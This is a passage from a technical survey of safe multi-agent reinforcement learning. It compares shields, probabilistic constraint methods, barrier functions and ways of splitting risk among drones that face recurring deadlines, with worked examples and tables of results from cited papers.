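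Agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using ordinary separate shields, where such shields existed. Their reward also approached that of a shielded learner with central control, which Adalat and colleagues use as an upper reference point. The bandit's own contribution is harder to judge. In Pressure Plate, for instance, only one contract was certified, so the bandit had nothing to select. Choosing contracts added little to the training time, but this comparison excludes the time spent building the library.

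Each of the six specifications requires some condition to hold at every step, and the labels of that step are enough to check it. None of them is a recurring deadline. In five of the environments the condition is a single proposition for each agent, while in Pressure Plate it combines several propositions for each door. Adalat and colleagues limit candidate formulas to depth 2, counting a proposition as depth 1, so "always $p$" reaches the limit when $p$ is a single proposition. A deadline written with nested "next" operators has a depth of at least $k+1$, so even $k=2$ exceeds the limit. An engineer can avoid the nesting by putting the counter into the labels. If $p$ means "my count for A is below $k$", then "always $p$" is the first drone's whole obligation. The search would still have to handle a product state that grows with every extra counter.

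### When agents see different things

Dividing a shield among agents is harder when they do not share the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) notes that the general problem is undecidable, so any algorithm that always finishes must sometimes fail to find a shield that exists.

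The basic method of Melcer and colleagues chooses a safe combination of action lists for every state. An agent that cannot tell some states apart may then take only the actions that are on its list in all of them, and some choices of lists leave it with no action. In their example, two agents must pick the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell the states apart. If the first agent always picks the same action, the second has no action that is safe in both states, but if the second always picks the same action, the first can match it or differ from it as each state requires. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues search them with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

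For the same reason, it is better to give fixed duties to drones that cannot see each other, such as always sending the same drone to A. Sending whichever drone is nearer is safe only if both know which one that is.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) presents shields that use past observations as well as the latest one. The engineer describes safe team behaviour as a process, for example a sequence of sets of states that the team should pass through. Each agent's local shield tracks every situation that fits the agent's observations so far, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In one example, two agents that see nothing reach their targets without colliding by following a fixed three-step sequence.

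With less restrictive instructions, the shield can run out of options. Yang and Yoshida tested agents that chose at random among the permitted actions on small grids with many obstacles. A cautious shield, which tended to keep agents where they were, is compared here with one that permitted as much as possible:

| 4×4 grid | Shield | Collisions | No safe action known | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
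| 2 agents | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 agents, see 2 cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 agents, see 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 agents, see nothing | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 agents, see 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 agents, see 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Although there were no collisions, in up to 41 per cent of runs a local shield reached a point where it could not offer any action that it knew to be safe. Such a failure would be serious for a deadline, because the count keeps rising while the drone has no safe instruction. Yang and Yoshida use the model checker PRISM to compute the lowest and highest possible probabilities of failure, so an engineer can reject such a shield before training a policy.

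### Shields that permit some risk

An ordinary shield leaves the drones stranded in the wind because it treats a one-in-ten chance of failure as certain failure. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a single-agent shield that enforces probability bounds. Its specification language, CPCTL, is a fragment of PCTL in which one probability bound can contain another. Once the counter is part of the state, "meet every deadline with probability at least 0.95" is a simple formula in CPCTL.

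The shield restricts the agent's action probabilities instead of removing actions outright. It adds a promised probability of success to the state. At each step, the agent picks a distribution over actions and a new promise for each possible next state, and the average of the new promises must be at least the old promise.

Suppose the drone is at C, the last visit of the mission is due now, and the flight to A succeeds with probability 0.9. If the current promise is 0.45, the drone may fly with probability 0.5 and otherwise stay, because $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. If the promise is 0.95, even always flying is not enough, so the shield must prevent the drone from arriving at C now with that promise.

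Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy under the shield satisfies the formula, even during training, and that the best of these policies achieves as much reward as any policy that satisfies the formula. If the neural network proposes a distribution that breaks the rule, the program mixes it with a known safe one until the mixture complies. They tested the method on four tasks, including a Pacman game with more than 100,000 states. In Pacman, the formula required a probability of at least 0.5 or 0.9 that the agent would always keep at least a 60 per cent chance of staying safe for ever.

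This shield needs the transition probabilities, whereas an ordinary shield needs only to know which transitions are possible. Extending it to a team would raise the shared-coin problem again, because the permitted distributions would be over joint actions, and drones that randomise separately cannot produce all of them.

### Safety in the shield, deadlines in the reward

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Guided by Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wang, Yang et al., 2023) divides the specification between a shield and the reward. In its driving task, vehicles must pass broken-down cars in the only open lane. The shield enforces a safe distance between vehicles. The other requirements, such as reaching the destination and not waiting too long at the obstruction, affect only the reward, which is the robustness of the STL formulas over recent steps.

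The shield uses a control barrier function, which is positive at safe distances and may fall towards zero only at a limited rate. For each action a vehicle proposes, the shield finds the nearest control input that respects this limit. The paper proves that the system stays safe if the barrier function is valid.

The measured results fall short of this. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision in the CARLA simulator.

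| Method | 3 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no shield | 65% | 20% |
| Ordinary reward, with shield | 74% | 64% |
| STL reward, with shield | 97% | 90% |

If the shield worked as the theorem describes, both shielded methods would reach 100 per cent. The proof relies on a simplified model of vehicle motion, which the simulator may not match. The difference between the last two rows shows that much of the safety came from the reward. Wang and colleagues' scheme would encourage vehicles to meet a deadline only through the reward, so the shield would not stop a vehicle from missing it.

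## Keeping a required probability while learning

When wind can make any flight to A fail, a drone that has to fly there cannot be guaranteed to meet its deadline, however early it leaves. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that a policy without violations may not exist in a random environment, so they limit the risk of a violation.

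The limit has to apply to a run of fixed length, because on an endless mission even a drone that misses one deadline in a thousand is certain to miss one eventually. The natural requirement is therefore a probability guarantee for each episode, including the first ones in training.

Limiting the risk of each action separately is not enough to keep a required probability. The shield of Jansen and colleagues permits an action if its risk is at most $1/\delta$ times the lowest risk then available. Suppose a drone at C faces the last deadline of its mission, and each attempt to reach A fails with probability 0.1. Each step it waits leaves one fewer attempt and makes missing the deadline ten times as likely. With $\delta=0.1$ the shield lets the drone wait at every step, even until the deadline has passed. With any larger $\delta$ the drone has to leave at once, so no value of $\delta$ makes it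 wait for a while and then leave in time.

### Slack

Slack is the number of steps by which an agent sets out earlier than the deadline requires. For example, a drone must visit A at least once in every ten steps and earns 1 for each step at C. Only the flight from C to A can fail, again with probability 0.1, and a failure leaves the drone at C. With slack $s$, the drone has $s+1$ attempts before the deadline, so it misses the deadline with probability $0.1^{s+1}$. When its flights succeed, it visits A every $10-s$ steps and earns $1-1/(10-s)$ per step on average.

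| Slack | Meets one deadline | Ten in a row | 100 in a row | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0.900 |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.889 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.875 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.857 |

A mission ten times as long needs one more step of slack to keep about the same probability. Each extra step of slack reduces the reward by a little more than the one before. At the largest possible slack, 8, the drone turns round as soon as it gets back to C. It then earns 0.5 per step and still misses one deadline in a billion.

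The drone can also vary its slack from visit to visit. If it must meet ten deadlines with probability 0.95, slack 1 on every visit is too little and slack 2 is more than it needs. If it uses slack 2 on six visits and slack 1 on the other four, it meets the deadlines with probability 0.955 and gets a reward of 0.881 per step.

All this requires knowing the failure rate, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. Lin and Tron state that no such guarantee is possible without some prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. The methods below differ mainly in how much they assume.

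### Counting the failures an agent can afford

*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) assumes that the agent knows which next states are possible for each action and which of them have probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, but not the exact probabilities or the rewards. The product state includes the number of steps left in the episode.

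The method measures how far each product state is from completing the task, counting only moves that succeed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A "go-to" policy always takes the shortest such route. A further assumption is that a failed move increases the distance by at most one, so each failure costs two steps, one for the move itself and one to make up the lost ground. With $m$ steps left and a distance of $d$, the agent can afford $\lfloor (m-d)/2\rfloor$ failures, and the go-to policy completes the task with probability at least

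$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor (m-d)/2\rfloor}\binom{m}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{m-i}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a distance of 4, the bound is 89 per cent for six steps and 96 per cent for eight. The bound is sometimes loose. It is 66 per cent for four steps but 59 per cent for five, although an extra step cannot make success less likely.

Before training, a program checks every action in every unfinished product state and removes it if the worst state that could follow has a bound below the required probability. The agent then trains with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return of each action in each state. The agent chooses only among the remaining actions, or takes the go-to action if none remain. After completing the task, it is free to collect reward until the episode ends. The theorem is that if the bound meets the required probability in every initial state, then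 every episode satisfies the constraint with at least that probability.

The proof has a gap because the agent may return to exploring after a few go-to steps. The proof groups runs by the time of the last exploratory action and assumes that the go-to policy succeeds as often within each group as overall. But runs that go well return to exploration, so the runs that stay with the go-to policy are disproportionately the unlucky ones.

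The guarantee can fail, even in a small example. A robot on a line has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.81. Moves towards the goal succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise take the robot one place back, while waiting and moving away always succeed. When the robot is two places from the goal with four steps left, every action could lead to a state whose bound is too low, so the robot follows the go-to policy and tries to move towards the goal. With probability 0.9, it is then one place away with three steps left. The algorithm lets it step back to collect a reward, since it can still succeed from there with probability $0.9^2=0.81$. With probability 0.1, it is instead three places away with three steps left, and succeeds with probability 0.729. Its overall probability of success is $0.9\times0.81+0.1\times0.729=0.802$, which is below the required 0.81. The example meets the theorem's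 conditions if the episode began one step earlier and no place is more than three moves from the goal.

The gap did not show in the experiments, where the agent exceeded the required probability in every reported setting. A simulated drone on an 8×8 grid had to pick up a package, deliver it to one of two places and return to base, with 20 steps for each stage. It earned reward for flying over certain cells, and each move went wrong with probability 0.1. With a required probability of 0.7, it completed the task in 85 per cent of 400,000 training episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, rewarded only for completing the task, completed it in 36 per cent. The drone delivered to the first place in its first episode, but later learned that it could collect more reward on the way to the second.

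The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, with the share of episodes that satisfied the constraint in brackets.

| Assumed failure rate (true rate 10%) | 50% required | 60% required | 70% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 205.8 (54%) | 195.9 (69%) | 193.9 (84%) |
| 15% | 175.4 (76%) | 176.7 (90%) | 155.5 (96%) |
| 20% | 141.6 (94%) | 144.1 (98%) | 130.6 (99%) |

Raising the required probability from 50 to 70 per cent reduced the reward by 6 per cent when the assumed failure rate was correct. Assuming twice the true failure rate reduced the reward by 31 per cent when the required probability was 50 per cent. In another test, doubling the time for each stage from 20 to 40 steps raised the reward per step from 2.5 to 4.8.

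The guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the formula, in which the drone may miss the deadlines for individual stages as long as it meets the total time limit.

### Bounds on every transition

Lin and colleagues removed this relaxation in 2023. They use a total automaton, which has a next state for every possible label. Runs that miss a time window go to a failure state. Their method also handles requirements such as "always stay in this region", which the 2021 method could not handle.

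The prior knowledge is now a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. If the engineer knows nothing about a transition, its bounds are 0 and 1. The program works backwards from the end of the episode, where each product state has value 1 if the automaton has accepted the run and 0 if it has failed. For earlier steps it computes

$$f_t(x)=\max_{a}\ \min_{\hat P}\ \sum_{x'}\hat P(x')\,f_{t+1}(x'),$$

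where $\hat P$ ranges over all distributions within the bounds for action $a$ in state $x$. The result is the highest probability of success that the agent can be sure of from state $x$.

Suppose the drone's engineer knows only that a flight to A succeeds with probability at least 0.8. The value at C is then 0.8 with one attempt left, 0.96 with two and 0.992 with three. To make a single visit on time with probability 0.98, the drone must set out with three attempts left, which is slack 2. If the engineer knew the true rate was 0.9, the drone could wait one step longer, because at least one of two attempts would succeed with probability 0.99.

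As before, the program removes any action that could lead to a state whose value is below the requirement. If no action is left, the agent switches to the policy that maximises $f$, and it must now follow that policy until it succeeds or fails. This closes the gap in the earlier proof, because the value meets the requirement when the agent switches, and the agent no longer gives up any progress it makes afterwards. The theorem requires only that the bounds are correct and that $f$ meets the requirement in every initial state.

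The same rule can make the agent too cautious. On a 6×6 grid, a robot had to make a pick-up, two deliveries and a return to base within 35 steps. In one example run, it switched at step 4 and never visited the cells with the highest reward.

A "multi-shot" version therefore divides the episode into parts, each with its own required probability. After completing a part, the robot may explore again. The probability of success in the whole episode is at least the product of the parts' required probabilities, so with four parts and an overall requirement of 0.9, each part's requirement can be $0.9^{1/4}\approx0.974$. The table gives the multi-shot version's average reward, with its success rate over 10,000 test episodes in brackets.

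| Assumed failure rate (true rate 3%) | 50% required | 70% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 79.0 (77%) | 56.0 (92%) | 49.8 (98%) |
| 8% | 49.3 (97%) | 39.7 (99%) | 38.8 (99.6%) |
| 13% | 40.6 (99%) | 39.6 (99%) | 20.7 (99.9%) |

The undivided version earned a reward of between 19.7 and 21.0 in every setting. Dividing the episode nearly quadrupled the reward in the most favourable case, but barely increased it when the assumed failure rate was high and the required probability was 90 per cent. With the correct failure rate, raising the required probability from 50 to 90 per cent reduced the reward by 37 per cent.

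Dividing the required probability equally among the parts of a mission can lose reward. Suppose the drone must make ten visits with an overall probability of 0.95, and each part of the mission contains one visit. Each part then needs a probability of 0.995, which slack 1 does not reach, so the drone uses slack 2 throughout. It succeeds on 99 per cent of missions but gives up the extra reward it could earn by mixing the two slacks. Lin and colleagues leave finding the best division to future work.

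### Switching between two policies

Both methods learn on a large table, because every state has a copy for each automaton state and each time step. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using two policies. One is a fixed go-to policy for completing the task. The other learns to maximise reward and ignores the task, so it needs only the original states. Before each episode, the agent chooses between them at random.

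The probability of choosing the go-to policy depends on how well it has done so far. After $n$ episodes under this policy, with $n_S$ successes and $n_F$ failures, the program computes a cautious estimate of its success rate, the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval:

$$\hat p=\frac{n_S+z^2/2}{n+z^2}-\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{n_S n_F}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

The constant $z$ sets the confidence level, with $z=2.58$ for 99 per cent. If the required probability is $p$, the agent chooses the go-to policy with probability $\min(1,\,p/\hat p)$. For example, 99 successes in 100 episodes give $\hat p=0.92$, so with $p=0.7$ the agent uses the go-to policy in 76 per cent of episodes. After 9,900 successes in 10,000 episodes, the share falls to 71 per cent.

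The proof counts every reward-seeking episode as a failure. The remaining episodes still succeed often enough if the true success rate is at least $\hat p$ and the go-to policy meets the requirement from every initial state. An engineer can check the second condition in advance using a formula like the 2021 bound or the backward calculation from 2023. For one state with 17 steps left, the formula gave 0.36 and the backward calculation gave 0.80. The formula took a fraction of a second, while the backward calculation took up to 35 seconds.

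The theorem guarantees the required probability only "with high confidence", because $\hat p$ is estimated from data. The 99 per cent confidence level applies to each estimate separately, and the program computes a new estimate after every go-to episode. Over a long training run, $\hat p$ is therefore likely to be slightly too high at some point. As before, the guarantee also covers only the relaxed formula.

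Lin and colleagues compared this method with the 2021 one on the same kind of delivery task. The switching agent satisfied the constraint at close to the required rate and earned more reward, while the 2021 method was more cautious than necessary. Both earned less as the required probability rose. Overestimating the failure rate lowered the 2021 method's reward but barely affected the switching agent, which relies on its own record of successes. The comparison lasted only 1,000 episodes, whereas the 2021 method's original experiment lasted 400,000. A short comparison favours the method with the smaller table.

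Switching works well for a delivery, because the agent can finish the task early and then collect reward. But a recurring deadline lasts until the end of the mission. The policy most likely to meet every deadline flies to A and stays there, earning nothing. If the drone used that policy in 90 per cent of missions and stayed at C in the rest, it would earn about 0.1 per step, compared with 0.889 for patrolling with slack 1. An engineer could instead use a patrol with slack 2 as the constraint policy. The drone would then need that patrol in 91 per cent of missions and would earn 0.886 per step.

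### Tracking the remaining risk

If the transition probabilities relevant to safety are known, the agent can decide during the episode where to take its permitted risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add the remaining risk to the state, as their later method SC2 does for more complex formulas. They prove that the agent stays within the risk limit throughout training. In tests with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the agent stayed within them and earned more reward than CPO and a PPO agent with a multiplier.

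*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the known probabilities with a neural network that estimates future cost. This gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the expected cost and the limit depends on how accurate the network is.

### Control barrier functions

The methods of Aksaray, Lin and their colleagues need a finite set of states. For a robot that moves continuously, a control barrier function, like the one in Wang and colleagues' driving shield, can do a similar job. It is a function $b(x,t)$ of the robot's state and the time that is at least zero as long as the robot can still meet the requirement. At every such state, some available control must satisfy

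$$\dot b+\alpha(b)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If $\alpha(b)=\gamma b$, then $b$ may fall quickly while it is large but must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero. A robot that starts with $b\ge0$ and always obeys the condition therefore never makes $b$ negative. Srinivasan and Coogan (2019), in *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications*, translated temporal-logic tasks for mobile robots into a series of such conditions.

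Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barrier functions to enforce signal temporal logic while the robot learns. Their tasks include visits to moving targets whose future paths are unknown. For a single target, the function is

$$b=\tau-\frac{D+v\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the current distance, $v$ the target's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ the strongest disturbance. The fraction is the time the robot needs if the target flees and the disturbance pushes against it throughout. The function $b$ is thus the slack in continuous time. If a charger is 40 metres away and moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the robot can count on 2 metres per second, it needs at most 27.5 seconds to get there in the next 30. Its slack is 2.5 seconds.

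When the robot has several tasks, the program first finds an order in which the robot can complete them all on time. It gives priority to orders with few repeated visits, because they leave more time for earning reward. Each task has its own barrier function, which subtracts the travel time for the whole route to that task and allows for the deadlines of later tasks. At any moment, the smallest of these functions constrains the robot.

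At each step, the learned policy outputs a control, and the program adds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition without exceeding the robot's top speed. If no such correction exists, the program relaxes the condition to $\dot b+\gamma b\ge-\epsilon$ and penalises $\epsilon$ heavily. Yüksel and colleagues prove that $b$ then never falls below $-\epsilon/\gamma$, so the robot is late by at most $\epsilon/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, it is at most two time units late. But the program chooses $\epsilon$ during the run without a preset limit, so the result does not guarantee a particular maximum delay. The theorem also assumes that the robot can move immediately in any direction.

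The simulations had episodes of 300 steps, and the robot earned reward for reaching a region and monitoring it. In one test it had to visit either of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 steps:

$$G_{[0,210]}F_{[0,90]}(\text{charger}_1\lor\text{charger}_2).$$

This is a recurring deadline that requires at least three visits per episode. The robot met it in 99.56 per cent of training episodes. In a harder test, it had to spend ten steps at each of two randomly moving targets, within set time windows, and visit a moving charger every 110 steps. It did so in 95.2 per cent of episodes. Most violations were late arrivals. The robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one in the first test and even less in the second, because it spent more time away from the region it was monitoring.

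Unlike the earlier methods, this one has no setting for the required probability, so the engineer has to run the robot to learn how often it is late.

### A second learning agent

All of these methods are for one agent, and their guarantees rely on facts about the environment that do not change. Lin and Tron extend this work to several robots by assuming that the robots do not affect each other. If they do, the first agent's transition probabilities include the second agent's policy:

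$$P^1(s'\mid s,a^1)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2).$$

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the probabilities each agent experiences change while the others learn. A bound that was correct at the start of training can therefore become false.

Suppose again that site A has room for one drone, and the second drone starts exploring it. If A is occupied on 30 per cent of the first drone's attempts, independently each time, a flight succeeds with probability $0.9\times0.7=0.63$ instead of 0.9, so a lower bound of 0.8 no longer holds. With slack 2, the first drone meets ten deadlines in a row only 59 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. Slack helps even less if the second drone stays at A for several steps, because consecutive attempts then fail together.

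A lower bound that must hold whatever the second drone does is zero, and therefore useless, because that drone could stay at A for the whole mission. As with shields, the solution is a promise that the second drone will stay out of A. If it keeps the promise, the bound returns to 0.9.

The switching method's estimated success rate has a similar weakness. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change when other agents update, even if its own policy stays the same. Its success rate can change for the same reason. Suppose the go-to policy has succeeded in 9,900 of 10,000 episodes, and a change in the second agent lowers its true success rate to 80 per cent. After another 1,000 episodes under this policy, the cautious estimate is still 97 per cent. If the required probability is 70 per cent, the agent uses the go-to policy in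 only 72 per cent of episodes, which guarantees success in 58 per cent of all episodes.

A limit on the other agent's speed is more durable because it holds whatever that agent learns. The barrier functions of Yüksel and colleagues would therefore still account for a charger on a vehicle that is itself learning, but not for another robot occupying the charger.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that the environment is Markovian again if the other agents stop learning. A team could thus train one agent at a time and keep the other policies fixed. It would need to recheck the bounds and success rates before each new agent starts to explore.

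## Dividing duties and risk, and certifying the team

Suppose the two drones fly a mission in the wind. The first is responsible for A and the second for B, and each must stay out of the other's site. The team must meet all its deadlines with probability 0.9. Each drone plans its own patrol, so an engineer has to turn the team's 0.9 into a target for each drone.

### How much risk each drone may take

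If the drones fail independently, each needs a success probability of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$. Without independence, the engineer can use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Each drone may then fail with probability 0.05, so it needs a success probability of 0.95.

The two targets stay close for larger teams. With ten drones, each must succeed with probability 0.9895 if failures are independent, and 0.99 under the union bound. However large the team, assuming independence allows each drone at most 5.4 per cent more risk than the union bound does, so an engineer loses little by not assuming it. If the assumption is wrong, the team can miss its requirement. Two drones that each succeed with probability 0.9487, but never fail on the same mission, give a team success rate of only 89.7 per cent. The union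 bound is stricter than necessary when failures coincide. If the same gusts ground both drones on the same missions, a success probability of 0.9 for each is enough.

As in the earlier table for a single drone, each drone has ten deadlines of ten steps each, and each flight has a one-in-ten chance of failing. The team results below assume the same slack on every visit and independent failures. The reward rates are for missions in which every flight succeeds.

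| Slack | One drone meets its ten deadlines | Team meets all twenty | Team reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 12% | 1.80 |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 1.78 |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 1.75 |

A team requirement of 0.9 falls between the success probabilities for slack 1 and slack 2. If each drone has to reach 0.949, it can use the earlier mix of slack 1 on four visits and slack 2 on six. The team then succeeds with probability 0.912, which leaves some of the permitted risk unused. An uneven split uses more of it. If one drone takes slack 1 on five visits and the other on four, their success probabilities are 0.946 and 0.955, and the team still reaches 0.903. Reward rises only slightly here, from 1.762 to 1.763 per step. If one drone's time at C were worth much more than the other's, the engineer should give that drone most of the risk. It could use slack 1 on nine of its ten visits if the other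 drone used slack 2 throughout.

### Planning against a partner that keeps its word

Splitting the risk is enough when each drone earns its own reward. If the reward depends on what both drones do, each also needs some idea of how its partner will behave. Assuming the worst makes a drone too cautious, and assuming perfect cooperation may be unrealistic.

Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, take a middle course. Each agent assumes that its partner will satisfy the partner's own specification with a stated probability, but is otherwise as unhelpful as possible. The permitted risks $\delta^1$ and $\delta^2$ must add up to at most the team's permitted risk. The agents' transitions are known and independent, and only the reward connects them. The first agent solves

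$$\max_{x}\ \min_{y}\ \sum_{h}\sum_{z,w} x_h(z)\,y_h(w)\,r_h(z,w),$$

where $z$ stands for a state and action of the first agent and $w$ for a state and action of its partner. The team's reward at step $h$ is $r_h(z,w)$, $x_h(z)$ is the probability that the first agent is in that state and takes that action, and $y_h(w)$ is the same for the partner. The maximum is over policies that satisfy the first agent's specification with probability at least $1-\delta^1$, and the minimum is over policies that satisfy the partner's with probability at least $1-\delta^2$. For a fixed $x$, the inner problem is a linear programme. Replacing it with its dual, which is a maximisation, turns the whole problem into one linear programme. The second agent solves the mirror image.

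The value of either programme is a lower bound on the reward that the two policies earn together, because the minimum is taken over a set of policies that includes the partner's actual one. The promise matters most when a partner could otherwise obstruct the first agent. For example, a partner that has to reach the far corner of a map cannot spend the whole episode blocking that agent.

The experiments used two agents on a grid. In the first task, each agent had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. In the second, each had to visit two places in order. The team received a reward of 2 per step when the agents were in different cells and 1 when they shared a cell.

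| Task and grid | Central controller: time | Reward | Separate policies: time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal each, 4×4 | 111 s | 30.95 | 2.2 s | 30.29 |
| One goal each, 8×8 | 9.5 hours | 38.95 | 57 s | 38.40 |
| Two goals each, 6×6 | 3.4 hours | 36.00 | 18 s | 35.94 |

Solving separate programmes saves time because each is much smaller. On the 8×8 grid, the central programme has 10.2 million variables and each separate one has about 23,000. The small loss of reward is weaker evidence, because this reward is easy to earn. In the first task, for instance, the goals are in different corners, so the agents rarely share a cell whatever they assume about each other.

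The lower bound can also be far below the true reward. For the drones, the worst partner that still meets its deadlines flies to B and stays there, earning nothing. The first drone's programme would therefore guarantee the team only about 0.88 per step, half of what the two patrols earn. The patrols would still be the best for that split of the risk, because neither drone's reward depends on the other.

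Kalagarla and colleagues plan with a known model and leave unknown transitions to future work. Their derivation also assumes two agents. With three, the inner problem would no longer be linear because it would contain the product of two partners' policies.

### When the agents know different things

*Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method that handles differences in what agents know, without dividing the team's requirement among them. All agents observe a shared state and each other's actions, and each also has a private local state. The team maximises its reward while satisfying a finite-trace LTL formula with at least a stated probability.

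The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all agents see. At each step the coordinator gives every agent a rule that assigns an action to each possible private state. Choosing these rules is a single-agent decision problem with partial observation, and solvers exist for such problems. If the formula splits into a shared part and one part per agent, each agent can replace the history of its private state with its current private state and the state of its own monitor.

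The coordinator can have a great many rules to choose from. If a drone at C has three actions and a private counter with ten values, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules for that drone alone. Kalagarla and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is intractable in general.

The algorithm handles the probability requirement with a multiplier, solving the problem for one multiplier value after another and returning a mixture of all $K$ resulting policies. At deployment, the agents pick one of these policies using random number generators with the same seed, which gives them the shared signal that independent drones lack. The agents may therefore follow a policy that ignores the specification on an individual mission. In one single-agent experiment, most of the policies met the requirement comfortably, but a few violated it and earned much more reward.

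The theorem bounds how far the mixture may fall short, but the bound is weak for realistic amounts of computation. If the multiplier is capped at $B$ and only the formula constrains the team, the loss of reward is at most $2B\sqrt{2\log 3/K}$. With $B=50$ and $K=100$, that is 14.8. In a single-agent test with these values and a required probability of 0.7, the policy earned a total reward of only 1.12, so the bound gives no useful guarantee about its reward. The theorem would also allow the satisfaction probability to drop to about 0.4, though the measured value was 0.71. Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.9 in this test lowered the reward from 1.31 to 0.94.

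The multi-agent experiment had two agents on a 5×15 grid with one-way lanes. One had to visit two places in an order that only it knew, and both had to stay in the lanes and avoid colliding. They satisfied the formula with probability 0.72, above the required 0.70, and earned a reward of 1.59.

### Assigning duties at random

So far the engineer has decided who does what. Lin and Tron let a coordinator decide before every episode. It chooses the probability $P_{i,k}$ with which robot $i$ takes on task $k$, and each robot then draws its task independently. A robot that draws no task spends the episode learning to earn reward. If $p_{i,k}$ is a lower bound on robot $i$'s chance of completing task $k$ and $V_{i,k}$ is the reward it expects to earn meanwhile, the coordinator solves

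$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{i,k}P_{i,k}V_{i,k}\quad\text{such that}\quad 1-\prod_i\big(1-P_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}\big)\ \ge\ P_k\ \text{ for every task } k,$$

where $P_k$ is the probability required for that task. At first, $p_{i,k}$ comes from known limits on the robot's failure rate. After 40 attempts at the task, the program switches to the cautious estimate from recorded successes that the policy-switching method also uses.

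Because the robots draw separately, two of them may take on the same task. Suppose two robots can each complete a task with probability 0.95, and the task must be completed with probability 0.9. If only one robot is eligible, it must take the task in 95 per cent of episodes. If both take it equally often, each must do so in 72 per cent of episodes, which uses 1.44 robots per episode on average. Giving a duty to one robot therefore leaves more time for earning reward, unless the robots' rewards differ greatly.

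In simulations with eight robots and four pickup-and-delivery tasks, the coordinator arrived at this kind of division without being instructed to. Two drones with good sensors, which earned the most by monitoring traffic, had no task in about 95 per cent of 2,000 episodes. Two drones with poorer sensors each took one of the two tasks with the lower required probability of success in about 70 per cent of episodes. Every task succeeded more often than required. As it recorded successes, the coordinator became less cautious and assigned fewer robots to tasks, which raised the total reward. Solving the assignment problem took less than 0.4 seconds per episode for 48 robots, and about 0.3 seconds for 20 robots with ten tasks.

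Each guarantee covers a single task. Two tasks had a required success probability of 0.9 and two had 0.7, so the union bound guarantees only that all four succeed together in at least 20 per cent of episodes. The guarantees also hold only with high confidence, and only in episodes where the solver finds an assignment. The solver may miss an assignment that exists, because the constraint is not convex.

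Correlated failures hurt a team that relies on backups, although they would help the drones with fixed duties. Two backup robots that each succeed with probability 0.7 give a 0.91 chance that at least one succeeds if they fail independently. If they fail only when the same traffic jam stops both, that chance is 0.7, and the formula overstates it.

### Shares of time instead of deadlines

Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning*, let the duties change during the run. Some agent must occupy each zone for at least a given share of the time. As in the single-agent method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the policies take the multipliers as inputs, and a zone's multiplier rises while the team neglects that zone. Each agent acts on its own position and its own copy of the multipliers. The agents keep their copies roughly equal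 by sharing which zones were occupied at which steps.

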